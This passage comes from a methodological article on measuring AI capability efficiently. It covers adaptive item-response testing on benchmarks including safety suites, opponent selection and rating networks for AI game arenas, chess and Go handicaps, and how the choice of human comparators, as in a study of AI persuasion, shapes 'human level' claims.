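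One study ranked sets of four new models on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model. It compared these rankings with those from the full datasets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The adaptive method averaged 0.75, a fixed subset with the same budget 0.71, and random items 0.62. The adaptive method and the fixed subset each came first in four of the nine combinations. The adaptive method also reports which pairs of models it cannot separate. Of the pairs it put in order, 99% were in the right order, but it declared 51% of pairs tied, when only 26% were tied on the full datasets.

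### Safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held back ten models, calibrated the questions on the others, and checked how closely a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the ten. Their target was a rank correlation of 0.90. The table shows how many questions the adaptive test had used when it first reached the target, and how the alternatives performed with the same number. The researchers chose the fixed subset to minimise the standard errors of the calibration models' ability estimates.

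| Benchmark | Questions used | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

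The adaptive test cut the number of questions by at least 80% on every benchmark where it reached the target. But random questions did equally well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where they reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. The fixed subset was never more than 0.05 behind the adaptive test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of 192 models by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, reports that its efficiency results agree with these.

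WMDP is the closest of the six to a dangerous-capability evaluation, because its questions cover biology relevant to making weapons. Careful selection raised the correlation on WMDP only from 0.86 to 0.90. Ranking ten models also gives little evidence of whether any of them is capable enough to be dangerous.

### What the savings depend on

These studies used banks of cheap questions that many models had already answered. Without those existing answers, calibration is expensive. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method yields a net saving only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Calibrating PaperBench on 102 agents, the number of models Fluid Benchmarking used, would cost nearly $1 million at $9,500 per run. Spagliardi and colleagues advise that running the whole test may be better for a one-off evaluation or a benchmark with few questions. They have not yet tried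 their method on agent tasks.

Estimates of task difficulty are uncertain when the calibration sample is small. One attempt by an earlier model gives at most 0.25 units of information about a task's difficulty, just as it does about ability. If 16 earlier models each attempt the task once, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.5 logits, or 87 Elo points, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. Some of this error averages out over many tasks, but an evaluator with ten trials can use at most ten.

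The bank also has to contain a suitable task at each step. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the adaptive test reached its reliability target after 31 questions when it chose from a bank of 5,236, but missed the target when the bank held a few hundred at most.

### When the bank holds a few dozen long tasks

Suppose an evaluator can run only ten trials from a bank of 30 agent tasks, whose difficulties are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and which all have a discrimination of 1. If the new model's ability is 0, the ten best-matched tasks give 2.41 units of information, and a random ten give 1.88 on average. It would take about 13 random tasks to match the best ten, so choosing perfectly reduces the number of trials by just over a fifth. A real adaptive test would reduce it by less, because the evaluator would use the first few trials to find the model's rough level.

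Selection matters more if the model's ability is 3, one unit above the difficulty of the hardest task, because the ten hardest tasks then give twice as much information as a random ten. But the evaluator can run the hardest tasks first without an adaptive procedure, and even those ten leave a standard error of 0.85 units, compared with 0.64 for the well-matched model.

Running ten eight-hour tasks one after another would also take 80 hours. An evaluator who runs five at once, updates the estimate and then runs the other five would need 16 hours, and could still move to harder tasks halfway through. Educational testers call this multistage testing. With so few trials, it probably loses little precision compared with updating after every task.

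Repeating the same few tasks gets more trials from a small bank, but the extra trials add less information than they appear to. *Enough is enough*, a post about the diminishing returns of adding questions to a benchmark, points out that information adds up in full only if ability is the only reason that results on different questions are correlated. Two attempts at one task also share whatever makes that task unusually easy or hard for the model, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

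### When the new model is stronger than every earlier one

According to Hofmann and colleagues, when a new model is better than all the models used in calibration, the adaptive test soon reaches the questions that every earlier model failed. Calibration gives those questions effectively the same difficulty rating, so the test can't tell the harder ones from the easier ones.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) measured how much this kind of extrapolation reduces the accuracy of predictions from fixed subsets. They used 30 earlier models to choose a tenth of each benchmark's questions, then predicted new models' full scores from those questions. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points, both when the earlier models resembled the new ones and when they came from the bottom half of the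 ranking and the new ones from the top 30%.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' best method | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Subset based on item response theory | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The method that was most accurate on similar models became one of the worst on stronger ones, because it relied on patterns that no longer held. The random sample, which uses no earlier results, was barely affected. New model families affected accuracy much less. When Bowyer and colleagues left out an entire model family and tested on it, their best method's error stayed at 1.9 points.

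Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, which compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. All the methods relied on the new model being similar to the earlier ones. They write that prediction therefore fails "just when it is most needed: at the evaluation frontier".

Both studies tested fixed subsets, so they don't show how an adaptive test would have performed. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, an anonymous paper, also finds that new models often don't behave like earlier ones, and proposes tailoring the subset to each model. Balkır and colleagues found some support for this on three models from families they hadn't used for calibration, where τ was 0.76 for the adaptive method, 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for the random sample. The fixed subset ranked the three models perfectly in five of the nine cases,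 but put them in roughly reverse order in two others, with no warning of the error.

To test ATLAS on newer models, Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used it to test 322 later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126 units, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. This increase is tolerable, but the later models were not necessarily stronger than the earlier ones.

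The medical test of Zheng and colleagues shows what happens when an adaptive test runs out of hard questions. Their bank held 2,815 questions, with difficulties from −1.11 to 1.44, and they ran it on 38 language models. The adaptive test needed 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Models in the middle of the bank's range needed about 23 questions. The strongest ones, with abilities above 2, needed about 70 because every question was too easy for them. The adaptive test also rated all seven models with a full-bank ability above 1.8 higher than the full bank did, by an average of 0.19 units.

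### Estimating the difficulty of harder tasks

Evaluators have several ways to estimate the difficulty of tasks that earlier models could not do.

**Predicted difficulty.** Truong and colleagues trained a simple model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, a method they call amortised calibration. Evaluators can then add a new question to the bank without first having many models answer it. On 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties explained results about as well as traditional calibration did, including results held back from the fit. But these were mostly short questions of kinds that earlier models had already attempted. The experiment gives little reason to trust a difficulty predicted from the description of a week-long agent task, which is a much larger extrapolation.

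Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which experts' predictions had a rank correlation above 0.8 with question parameters estimated from language models' answers. This suggests that experts can put questions roughly in order of difficulty. It doesn't show that they can judge how much harder one question is than another, which an evaluator needs to know to estimate a model's ability from the questions it passes.

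People can do some tasks that defeat every earlier AI model, and their pass rates can show how hard those tasks are. Zheng and colleagues' question bank came from a national exam for medical students, and its difficulty ratings are based on the answers of more than 40,000 of them, so the ratings didn't depend on which AI models existed. The questions still weren't hard enough to measure the best models, because they were written for students and those models were well above that level. For long tasks, the evaluator would also have to pay skilled people to attempt each one.

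**Generated tasks.** Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It produced 64 candidates at a time, and the researchers kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. On held-back inputs, the predicted difficulty differed from the target by an average of 0.15 units, but this doesn't show how hard models actually find the questions. The researchers also gave generated questions to 35 real models. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions. Generated questions could fill gaps within the existing range of difficulty, but nobody has shown that they reliably extend it.

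**Anchor tasks.** An evaluator can place new, harder tasks on the old scale by giving some models both the old tasks and the new ones. Li and colleagues used this principle to join sets of questions that they had calibrated separately, and it worked well because thousands of models had answered every question. The new tasks' difficulty is much less certain when the earlier models nearly always fail them. For example, if the strongest earlier model has an ability of 2 and the new tasks have a difficulty of 4, it passes 12% of the time, and ten trials give an estimate of the tasks' common difficulty with a standard error of about one unit. If the new tasks are all one unit easier than the evaluator believes, a new model's rating based on them will be one unit too high, however many trials it takes.

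Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly as new models appear. Bowyer and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, but the calibration has to keep up with the strongest models. When they drew the earlier models from the bottom 70% of the ranking instead of the bottom half, their best method's error on the top 30% fell from 11.4 points to 8.6. A random sample still did better, with an error of 3.8 points. The first model to pass a new level of ability will always arrive before the results needed to calibrate that level, so its rating should be provisional, and the evaluator can revise it once other strong models have attempted the same tasks.

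Zhang and colleagues' own method starts from a random sample of questions and uses earlier models' results only to adjust the average. In Bowyer and colleagues' test on stronger models, it reduced the error from 3.8 points to 3.6. The gain is small, but the method depends much less on good calibration than the others do. However, it estimates the score on the whole question bank, so it can't rate a model that would answer every question correctly.

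## Choosing which opponents to play

Rival models are less likely than a fixed set of tasks to become too easy, because the rivals improve too. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and the social game Werewolf to Game Arena, a platform where AI models already played each other at chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes games as a test that gets harder as the competitors get better.

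An opponent's rating is also an estimate. A game gives evidence only about the difference in strength between the two players, so errors in the opponents' ratings carry over into a new model's rating. An evaluator who chooses opponents is in effect planning a network, in which the players are points and the games are links between them.

### The network of games

If player i has a chance p of beating player j, each game between them gives p(1 − p) units of information about the gap in their abilities. Multiplying by the number of games gives the weight of the link. The information matrix for all the ratings follows directly:

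- The entry for two different players is minus the weight of their link.
- The entry for a player with itself is the sum of the weights of all that player's links.

This matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian. Each row adds up to zero because the rating scale has no natural zero point. To get standard errors, the evaluator fixes one player's rating, deletes that player's row and column, and inverts the remaining matrix.

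Suppose three opponents, A, B and C, have ratings of 1500, 1700 and 1900. A and B have played 60 games, B and C have played 60, and A and C have never met. A new model, which the evaluator guesses is near 1900, plays 12 games against each. The matrix is then:

| | Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.18 | −0.99 | −2.19 | −3.00 |
| A | −0.99 | 11.94 | −10.95 | 0 |
| B | −2.19 | −10.95 | 24.09 | −10.95 |
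| C | −3.00 | 0 | −10.95 | 13.95 |

Simple networks don't require inverting a matrix. Each link's variance is one divided by its weight, and the variances add up along a chain of links. If two separate routes join the same pair of players, the information from the routes adds up. The next table compares this plan with three others that also use 36 games.

| The model's 36 games | Standard error of its gap to A | Standard error of its gap to C |
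|---|---|---|
| All against A | 101 Elo points | 125 |
| All against B | 86 | 86 |
| All against C | 94 | 58 |
| 12 against each | 85 | 75 |

C is the best opponent for finding out whether the model is stronger than C. If the evaluator wants to compare the model with A, who might be a human player, B is the best opponent, because games against A are too predictable and C is two uncertain links away from A. If the three opponents had already played each other thousands of times, those links would add almost no error, and C would be the best opponent for both purposes.

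*Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) uses the network to rewrite D-optimality, the criterion that minimises the joint uncertainty of all the estimates. The determinant that D-optimality maximises is a sum with one term for each set of links that is just sufficient to connect all the players. Each term is the product of the weights in that set. The determinant is zero if the network is in separate pieces and large if links with large weights connect the players in many ways.

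### Why the leanest plans are chains

A group of m players has m − 1 independent gaps, so an evaluator has to use at least m − 1 pairings. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) proves that any D-optimal plan with only m − 1 pairings is a chain, in which each player meets the next, with the same number of games in every pairing. A star, in which one player meets all the others, is therefore never D-optimal with four or more players.

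A chain is D-optimal when every pair of players satisfies this condition:

information in one direct game × sum of (1 / information in one game) over the links between them ≤ 1

For players spaced evenly along the scale, the condition holds once neighbours are at least about 184 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger one scores 74%. With four players spaced 200 points apart, 100 games in a chain match 124 games divided equally among all six pairs. A star needs 130 games if the second-weakest player is at its centre, and nearly 240 if the weakest is. Testing every AI model against the same human novice uses a star with the weakest player at its centre.

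If the players are all equally strong, the best plan is to play every pair equally often. When Röttger and colleagues simulated groups with increasingly unequal abilities, the best plan used fewer pairs on average and equal pairing became less efficient. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the best pairs can depend strongly on the abilities the comparisons are meant to measure. An evaluator usually needs to run a few exploratory games before planning the rest.

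D-optimality is suited to estimating all the gaps. If only the gap between the first and last players in a chain matters, a long chain is wasteful because each extra link adds error. The table shows 100 games divided equally among the links between two players 800 points apart.

| Players in between | Gap at each link | Standard error of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 175 Elo points |
| 1 | 400 | 121 |
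| 3 | 200 | 163 |
| 7 | 100 | 290 |

The ideal link for this purpose is about 420 points long, and adding a player in the middle helps only if the whole gap is more than about 580 points. But the stronger side scores 92% across a 420-point link, and estimates from such lopsided scores are sensitive to small errors in the assumed success curve. Shorter links are safer if the evaluator can run the extra games.

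### Connecting people to a much stronger model

Games between AI systems usually cost far less than games with people, so an evaluator can build most of the chain from AI players. Suppose a weak human is rated 1400, a strong human 2000 and a new model 2600. In 30 games against the model, the weak human would win 0.03 games on average and the strong human about one.

Instead, the evaluator could use a series of AI players spaced 200 rating points apart, from 1400 up to the new model, and run 1,000 games between each pair of neighbours. Each human then plays 30 games against the AI player at their own level. The estimated gap to the model has a standard error of 71 points for the weak human and 67 points for the strong human. Almost all of this error comes from the human games. The weak human's 30 games alone give a standard error of 63 points, and the six sets of AI games between 1400 and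 2600 raise it to 71.

The arithmetic assumes that a 200-point step means the same thing at every point in the chain. If it doesn't, a pure chain can't reveal the error, because there is only one route between any two players. The developers of Leela Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, rated each new network by matching it against its predecessor. According to *SAI* (2019), which describes a later Go project, ratings made this way are believed to be inflated, particularly when a network has to beat its predecessor to be accepted. A likely reason is that some networks pass by luck, and the luck accumulates along the chain. The SAI team instead played each network against several others of similar strength. Their matches covered about 1,000 players and 13,000 pairings, an average of 26 opponents per player.

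A practical compromise is to keep most games between neighbours but use perhaps a tenth of the AI games for pairs two steps apart. If each player scores 76% against the one 200 points below, it should score 91% against the one 400 points below. A clearly different score shows that the steps don't add up as they should in the rating model.

### Pairing rules on live platforms

Chatbot Arena has to choose two models for every visitor's prompt. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, give the rule from the platform's 2024 paper. Each pair gets a weight, and a pair with a higher weight is more likely to appear:

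weight = √(p(1 − p) / n) − √(p(1 − p) / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and the weight is how much one more vote would reduce the standard error of the pair's win rate. Among pairs with 100 votes each, an evenly matched pair is 1.7 times as likely to appear as one where the stronger model wins 90% of the time. An evenly matched pair with 25 votes is nearly eight times as likely to appear as an evenly matched pair with 100. The rule therefore mostly adds votes to the pairs that have the fewest, and in Sargent and colleagues' simulations it came close to uniform pairing.

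The platform has since used other rules. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that the platform changes the weights as models join and leave, and *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) reports that it shows models with high or uncertain scores more often. Sargent and colleagues tested a variant of a 2025 rule that triples the weight of each model in the top 30%, which makes a pair of top models nine times as likely to appear as a pair of lower ones. Favouring strong models keeps visitors satisfied, so statistical precision is only one aim.

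Inclusion Arena places a new model by binary search. The model plays a set number of games against the middle-ranked model, moves to the upper or lower half of the ranking depending on the result, and repeats the process there. The search stops when the model wins about half its games or when fewer than three candidates remain. With 49 models, this takes about five opponents. The search is likely to pick the wrong half only when the opponent is of similar strength, so the resulting error in rank is usually small. In ten games against a model 100 points weaker, the new model would lose more games than it wins about 11% of the time.

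After placement, Inclusion Arena uses proximity sampling, which pairs models only if their ratings are within a set distance and favors pairs that have played few games. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models spread over 1,000 Elo points and found that a distance of about 150 points recovered the true ratings best. A much smaller distance left the network of matches poorly connected, and a larger one wasted games on predictable results. In a related calculation, proximity sampling gave a total rating variance 37% lower than random pairing after 10,000 games, and 32% lower after a million. Random pairing would therefore need roughly 1.5 to 1.6 times as many games for the same precision. The saving would be smaller if the models were closer in ability.

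Researchers can also save games by answering a narrower question. Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes on ten models to find the best one. Uniform pairing identified it with the required confidence in 38% of trials. This rose to 52% when nine in ten votes went to pairs that included a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best, and to 74% when the researchers also used an AI judge's predictions, corrected against the simulated human votes.

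*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method for finding the models that no other model beats on every skill, such as mathematics, coding and writing. The method stops testing a model once its status is clear, but keeps it available as an opponent. When the researchers replayed votes from three arena datasets, methods with uniform sampling needed 1.2 to 301 times as many comparisons as this one. The largest ratios came from a baseline with a much less efficient estimator. The fairest baseline, the same method without early elimination, needed 4 to 17 times as many. In synthetic tests where every inferior model was equally hard to rule out, early elimination saved almost no comparisons.

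An evaluator with a few dozen games is unlikely to save this much, because elimination requires enough evidence to settle some cases early. Even large platforms often lack that evidence. Sargent and colleagues looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ratings

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the ratings. Sargent and colleagues warn that if the model is only approximately right, different pairing rules can produce different ratings, and even different rankings, however many games are played. No single set of ratings then fits every pair's results exactly, so the fitted ratings are a compromise, influenced most by the pairs that play most often.

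Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. A is the favourite against both of the others, so the results don't form a circle. But no set of three ratings fits all three results, because A's results against B imply that A has the higher rating, yet B does much better than A against C. With unlimited data and equal numbers of games for each pair, the Bradley–Terry ratings put B about 25 Elo points ahead of A. If 90% of the games are between A and B, and the rest are divided equally between the other two pairs, A comes out 30 points ahead.

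The correction is to weight each result by one over the probability, at the time, that the platform would choose that pair. In the example, a game between A and B would get a weight of 1/0.9 and every other game a weight of 1/0.05, which puts B ahead again. This requires the platform to record the probabilities and give every pair some minimum chance of playing.

Sargent and colleagues tested the correction with simulated votes on ten models. They calculated 90% confidence intervals for the rating gap between every pair and checked how often each interval contained the value that equal pairing would give. The table shows the result for the worst pair. Each rule also chose a pair at random one time in ten.

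| Pairing rule | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Closely rated pairs more often | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| Variant of its 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |

The correction makes the ratings noisier because it gives very large weights to a few results from rare pairs. It also can't fix strict proximity sampling, in which models with very different ratings are never paired. Sargent and colleagues proved that if the chance of choosing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate at the usual speed, even with an AI judge's help. A platform therefore has to keep running some games with predictable results.

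The corrected ratings weight every pair equally, which is reasonable but not the only option. Someone choosing between the two best models may care more about how they do against each other than against weak ones. Evaluators should at least report how often each pair played.

With thirty games, this bias is rarely the main problem. The change in the example is 55 points, while thirty even games give a standard error of 63 points. Close opponents are still the better choice with so few games, and large inverse weights would probably do more harm than good. With thousands of games, the random error shrinks to a few points, and the bias can easily exceed it.

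### Handicaps in Go

When even the best available opponent is much too weak, a handicap can make the result uncertain again. A handicap's value in Elo points is the rating gap at which it makes the game even. The evaluator subtracts this value from the actual gap before using the Elo formula. If a model is 800 points stronger than its opponent, a handicap worth 700 points makes each game about 23 times as informative. The evaluator then adds the 700 points back to get the model's rating.

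Go has long had a handicap system, in which the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. *Go-Go-Go* (2026) explains that the number of stones conventionally equals the difference in the players' ranks and is meant to give them roughly equal chances.

Handicap stones don't all have the same effect, though. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (2016) compared games on either side of the rank differences at which the handicap changes. Giving the weaker player two stones instead of only the first move reduced the stronger player's chance of winning by 30 to 45 percentage points. A third stone reduced it by another 20 to 30 points. The estimate for the fourth was less precise, at 20 to 50 points, because there were fewer such games.

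To convert these drops into Elo points, the evaluator has to know the chance of winning from which each drop starts, because the same percentage drop is worth more points when that chance is very high or very low. If each drop is centred on a 50% chance of winning, the change to two stones is worth about 215 to 335 Elo points and the third stone about 140 to 215.

Uncertainty in the handicap's value also adds to the uncertainty in the model's rating. If thirty nearly even games leave a standard error of 63 points and the handicap's value has a standard error of 100, the rating's standard error is 118. More games against the same opponent at the same handicap cannot bring it below 100.

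### Odds matches in chess

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a piece. Much of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program with versions trained for odds games. These versions have played more than a million games on Lichess, a free chess website, according to the forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They started without their queen in nearly 700,000 of those games and without a knight in 89,000.

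Knight odds are enough to make games between programs and grandmasters competitive, but the results depend heavily on the program. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Leela's specialised network, also giving knight odds, won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Those scores put Komodo about 120 Elo points below its opponents and Leela about 280 above Lenderman.

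The usual conversion starts from the human opponent's rating and adds the gap implied by the score:

performance rating = opponent's rating + 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

In a discussion titled *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman applied this to Leela's games against a player whose over-the-board rating he estimated at 2560. Leela had won 25 rapid games, drawn 2 and lost 1, a score of 93%, which put its performance 446 points above the opponent's rating, at just over 3000. Kaufman called the extrapolation speculative and said the result was probably lucky. A similar calculation in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, based on a 97% score against a player rated 2454, gave about 3050. Both figures rely on lopsided scores, at the far end of the curve.

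These are ratings for Leela without a knight. Converting them into a rating for ordinary chess requires the value of the knight in Elo points, which nobody can measure directly against people because the full-strength program wins almost every game. That value also isn't fixed, because skill at giving odds is partly separate from skill at ordinary chess. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a new search method for Leela that added about 150 Elo points to its odds ratings against people. With the older method, searching longer helped only up to a point. At queen odds, examining more than about 800 positions per move made Leela play more like an ordinary strong engine, which works less well in odds games.

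Results also depend on colour and time limit. The Leela team's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that its rook-odds version would perform at about 2650 on Lichess's scale with white and 2500 with black, or between 2300 and 2500 on the international scale. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) adjusts players' results for colour and time limit to compare them at queen odds.

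Larger handicaps don't always have the expected effect. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a match to Leela at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he did better than at knight odds, but had expected the extra material to make more of a difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela's performance rating without two knights was only 1743, when about 2000 had seemed more likely. That rating came from five games, three of them against juniors whose ratings probably understated their strength.

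The large online record has a different weakness, because players choose their own handicaps and decide when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning may move on to harder odds, while those who keep losing stay interested. People may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Both effects would make Leela look stronger. A fixed match length avoids the first problem. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to win more games than they lost in 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds.

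The safest use of a handicap is to compare two models that play the same people with the same handicap. If the handicap weakens both models equally, its effect cancels out. To place a model on the ordinary rating scale, an evaluator should first measure how many rating points the handicap is worth in games between AI players of known strength, then test the model against people using at least two sizes of handicap. If the sizes give clearly different ratings for the model, the conversion from handicap to rating points is wrong.

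### Weaker opponents as question-setters

Many tasks have no obvious handicap like removing a knight in chess. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, found another use for opponents that are too weak to compete. In their game, six AI models took turns setting multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code would output. Running the code gave the correct answer, so a model could set a question without being able to solve it. The prompt encouraged each model to write questions that it could answer but its rivals could not.

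Questions from the weaker models still separated the stronger ones reliably. The models could write questions that favoured themselves, so an evaluator should take questions from several models. The method needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it compares only the models that answer the questions. Comparing the models' ability with that of humans still requires people to attempt some of the same questions.

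## Choosing the people a model is compared with

Chess players have ratings that an evaluator can look up, but most tasks, such as fixing software or changing a stranger's mind, have no such ratings. The evaluator therefore has to choose people, test them and use their results as the baseline. This means deciding which population to draw the people from, which point in that population's range of skill to compare the model with, and what conditions the people work under. Changing any one of these decisions can change whether the same model counts as "human level".

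### What "human level" leaves open

METR recruits and times people who have roughly the expertise that the job would require, rather than randomly chosen members of the public. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, explains that the latter wouldn't normally do these tasks, so their times would reveal little about real work.

Comparing a model only with people who can do the task makes the results easier to apply, but it hides how rare a skill is. Filan, the interviewer, points out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long as people who can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Compared with the general public, a model that does both would be ordinary at multiplication and exceptional at differential equations, but the two tasks look equally hard if only capable people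 count. Rein answers that METR wants to separate the length of a task from the expertise it needs, because models that solve olympiad problems can still fail at mundane work with many steps.

How skilled the chosen people are matters just as much. Suppose programmers' abilities have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, and a model is 100 points above their average. The model is stronger than 69% of programmers and has an expected score of 64% against the average one. Against a programmer at the 95th percentile, its expected score is only 21%. If the evaluator recruits specialists whose average is 300 points above that of all programmers, with the same spread, the model is stronger than only 16% of the specialists.

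"Better than the best person tested" is an especially inconsistent standard, because the best of a large group is usually stronger than the best of a small one. With the same spread, the best of ten programmers is on average about 310 points above the mean, and the best of a hundred is about 500 above. A percentile fixed in advance doesn't have this problem.

The conditions people work under include the time limit, tools, pay and prior knowledge of the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared METR staff who maintained some of METR's software with skilled outside contractors on the same problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and produced a fix that still needed changes. OpenAI's o1 scored zero on all five attempts at this problem. The model's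 time horizon was 39 minutes, meaning that it should succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its result is therefore surprisingly bad if the maintainer's time is used as the length of the task, but about as expected if the contractor's time is used.

The tools people are allowed to use can also change the result. *WeirdML time horizons* compares models with a median AI researcher working without AI help, and notes that people with AI help would finish sooner, which would lower the time horizon measured for the same model.

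A useful claim about human-level performance therefore has to specify all three choices, for example "as good as the median software engineer with five years' experience, given eight hours, a web browser, no AI tools and no previous knowledge of the code".

### Debate champions, canvassers and crowd workers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much the comparator can affect a result. The study consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change in a control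 group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a tournament | 87 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
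| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the issues themselves. The tournament that selected the stronger crowd workers had 1,154 entrants. Everyone except the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, who had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations, also earned £140 an hour.

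The AI systems beat every group, but the size of their lead depended on whom they were compared with. They moved opinions nearly three times as far as random crowd workers and about 1.4 times as far as the coached debaters. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the 1.0-point improvement in the debaters' own persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

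The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Readers worried about AI systems persuading people online should use the unrestricted result, because nothing slows a chatbot down there, and use the restricted result only to judge whether AI makes better arguments word for word.

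The table doesn't isolate the effect of skill. The tournament winners moved opinions 2.5 points further than random crowd workers did, but they also had twice the hourly pay, large prizes and three hours of practice. To measure how much each factor contributes, an evaluator has to vary them separately.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers are a stronger comparator here than on policy questions because fundraising is their job and their firm had raised money for this charity before.

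The advantage on policy questions was much smaller when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The study also provides no evidence about speech or about persuaders the audience already trusts. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human replies but also prevented people from using prepared passages. Experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than any group in the table.

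### More people or more trials with each

A group's average result is uncertain because people differ and because the same person does better on some trials than on others. If n people each complete m trials, the variance of the group's average is

variance = σ²(person)/n + σ²(trial)/(nm)

Here σ(person) is the standard deviation of true ability across people, and σ(trial) is the standard deviation of one person's results around their true ability. Adding people reduces both terms, while adding trials with the same people reduces only the second.

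Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a model with the average member of a club whose members' abilities have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. If the model plays one nearly even game against a member, the resulting estimate of the gap between their abilities has a standard deviation of about 347 points. The table shows four ways to use 30 games.

| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 person, 30 games | 210 Elo points |
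| 3 people, 10 games each | 132 |
| 10 people, 3 games each | 90 |
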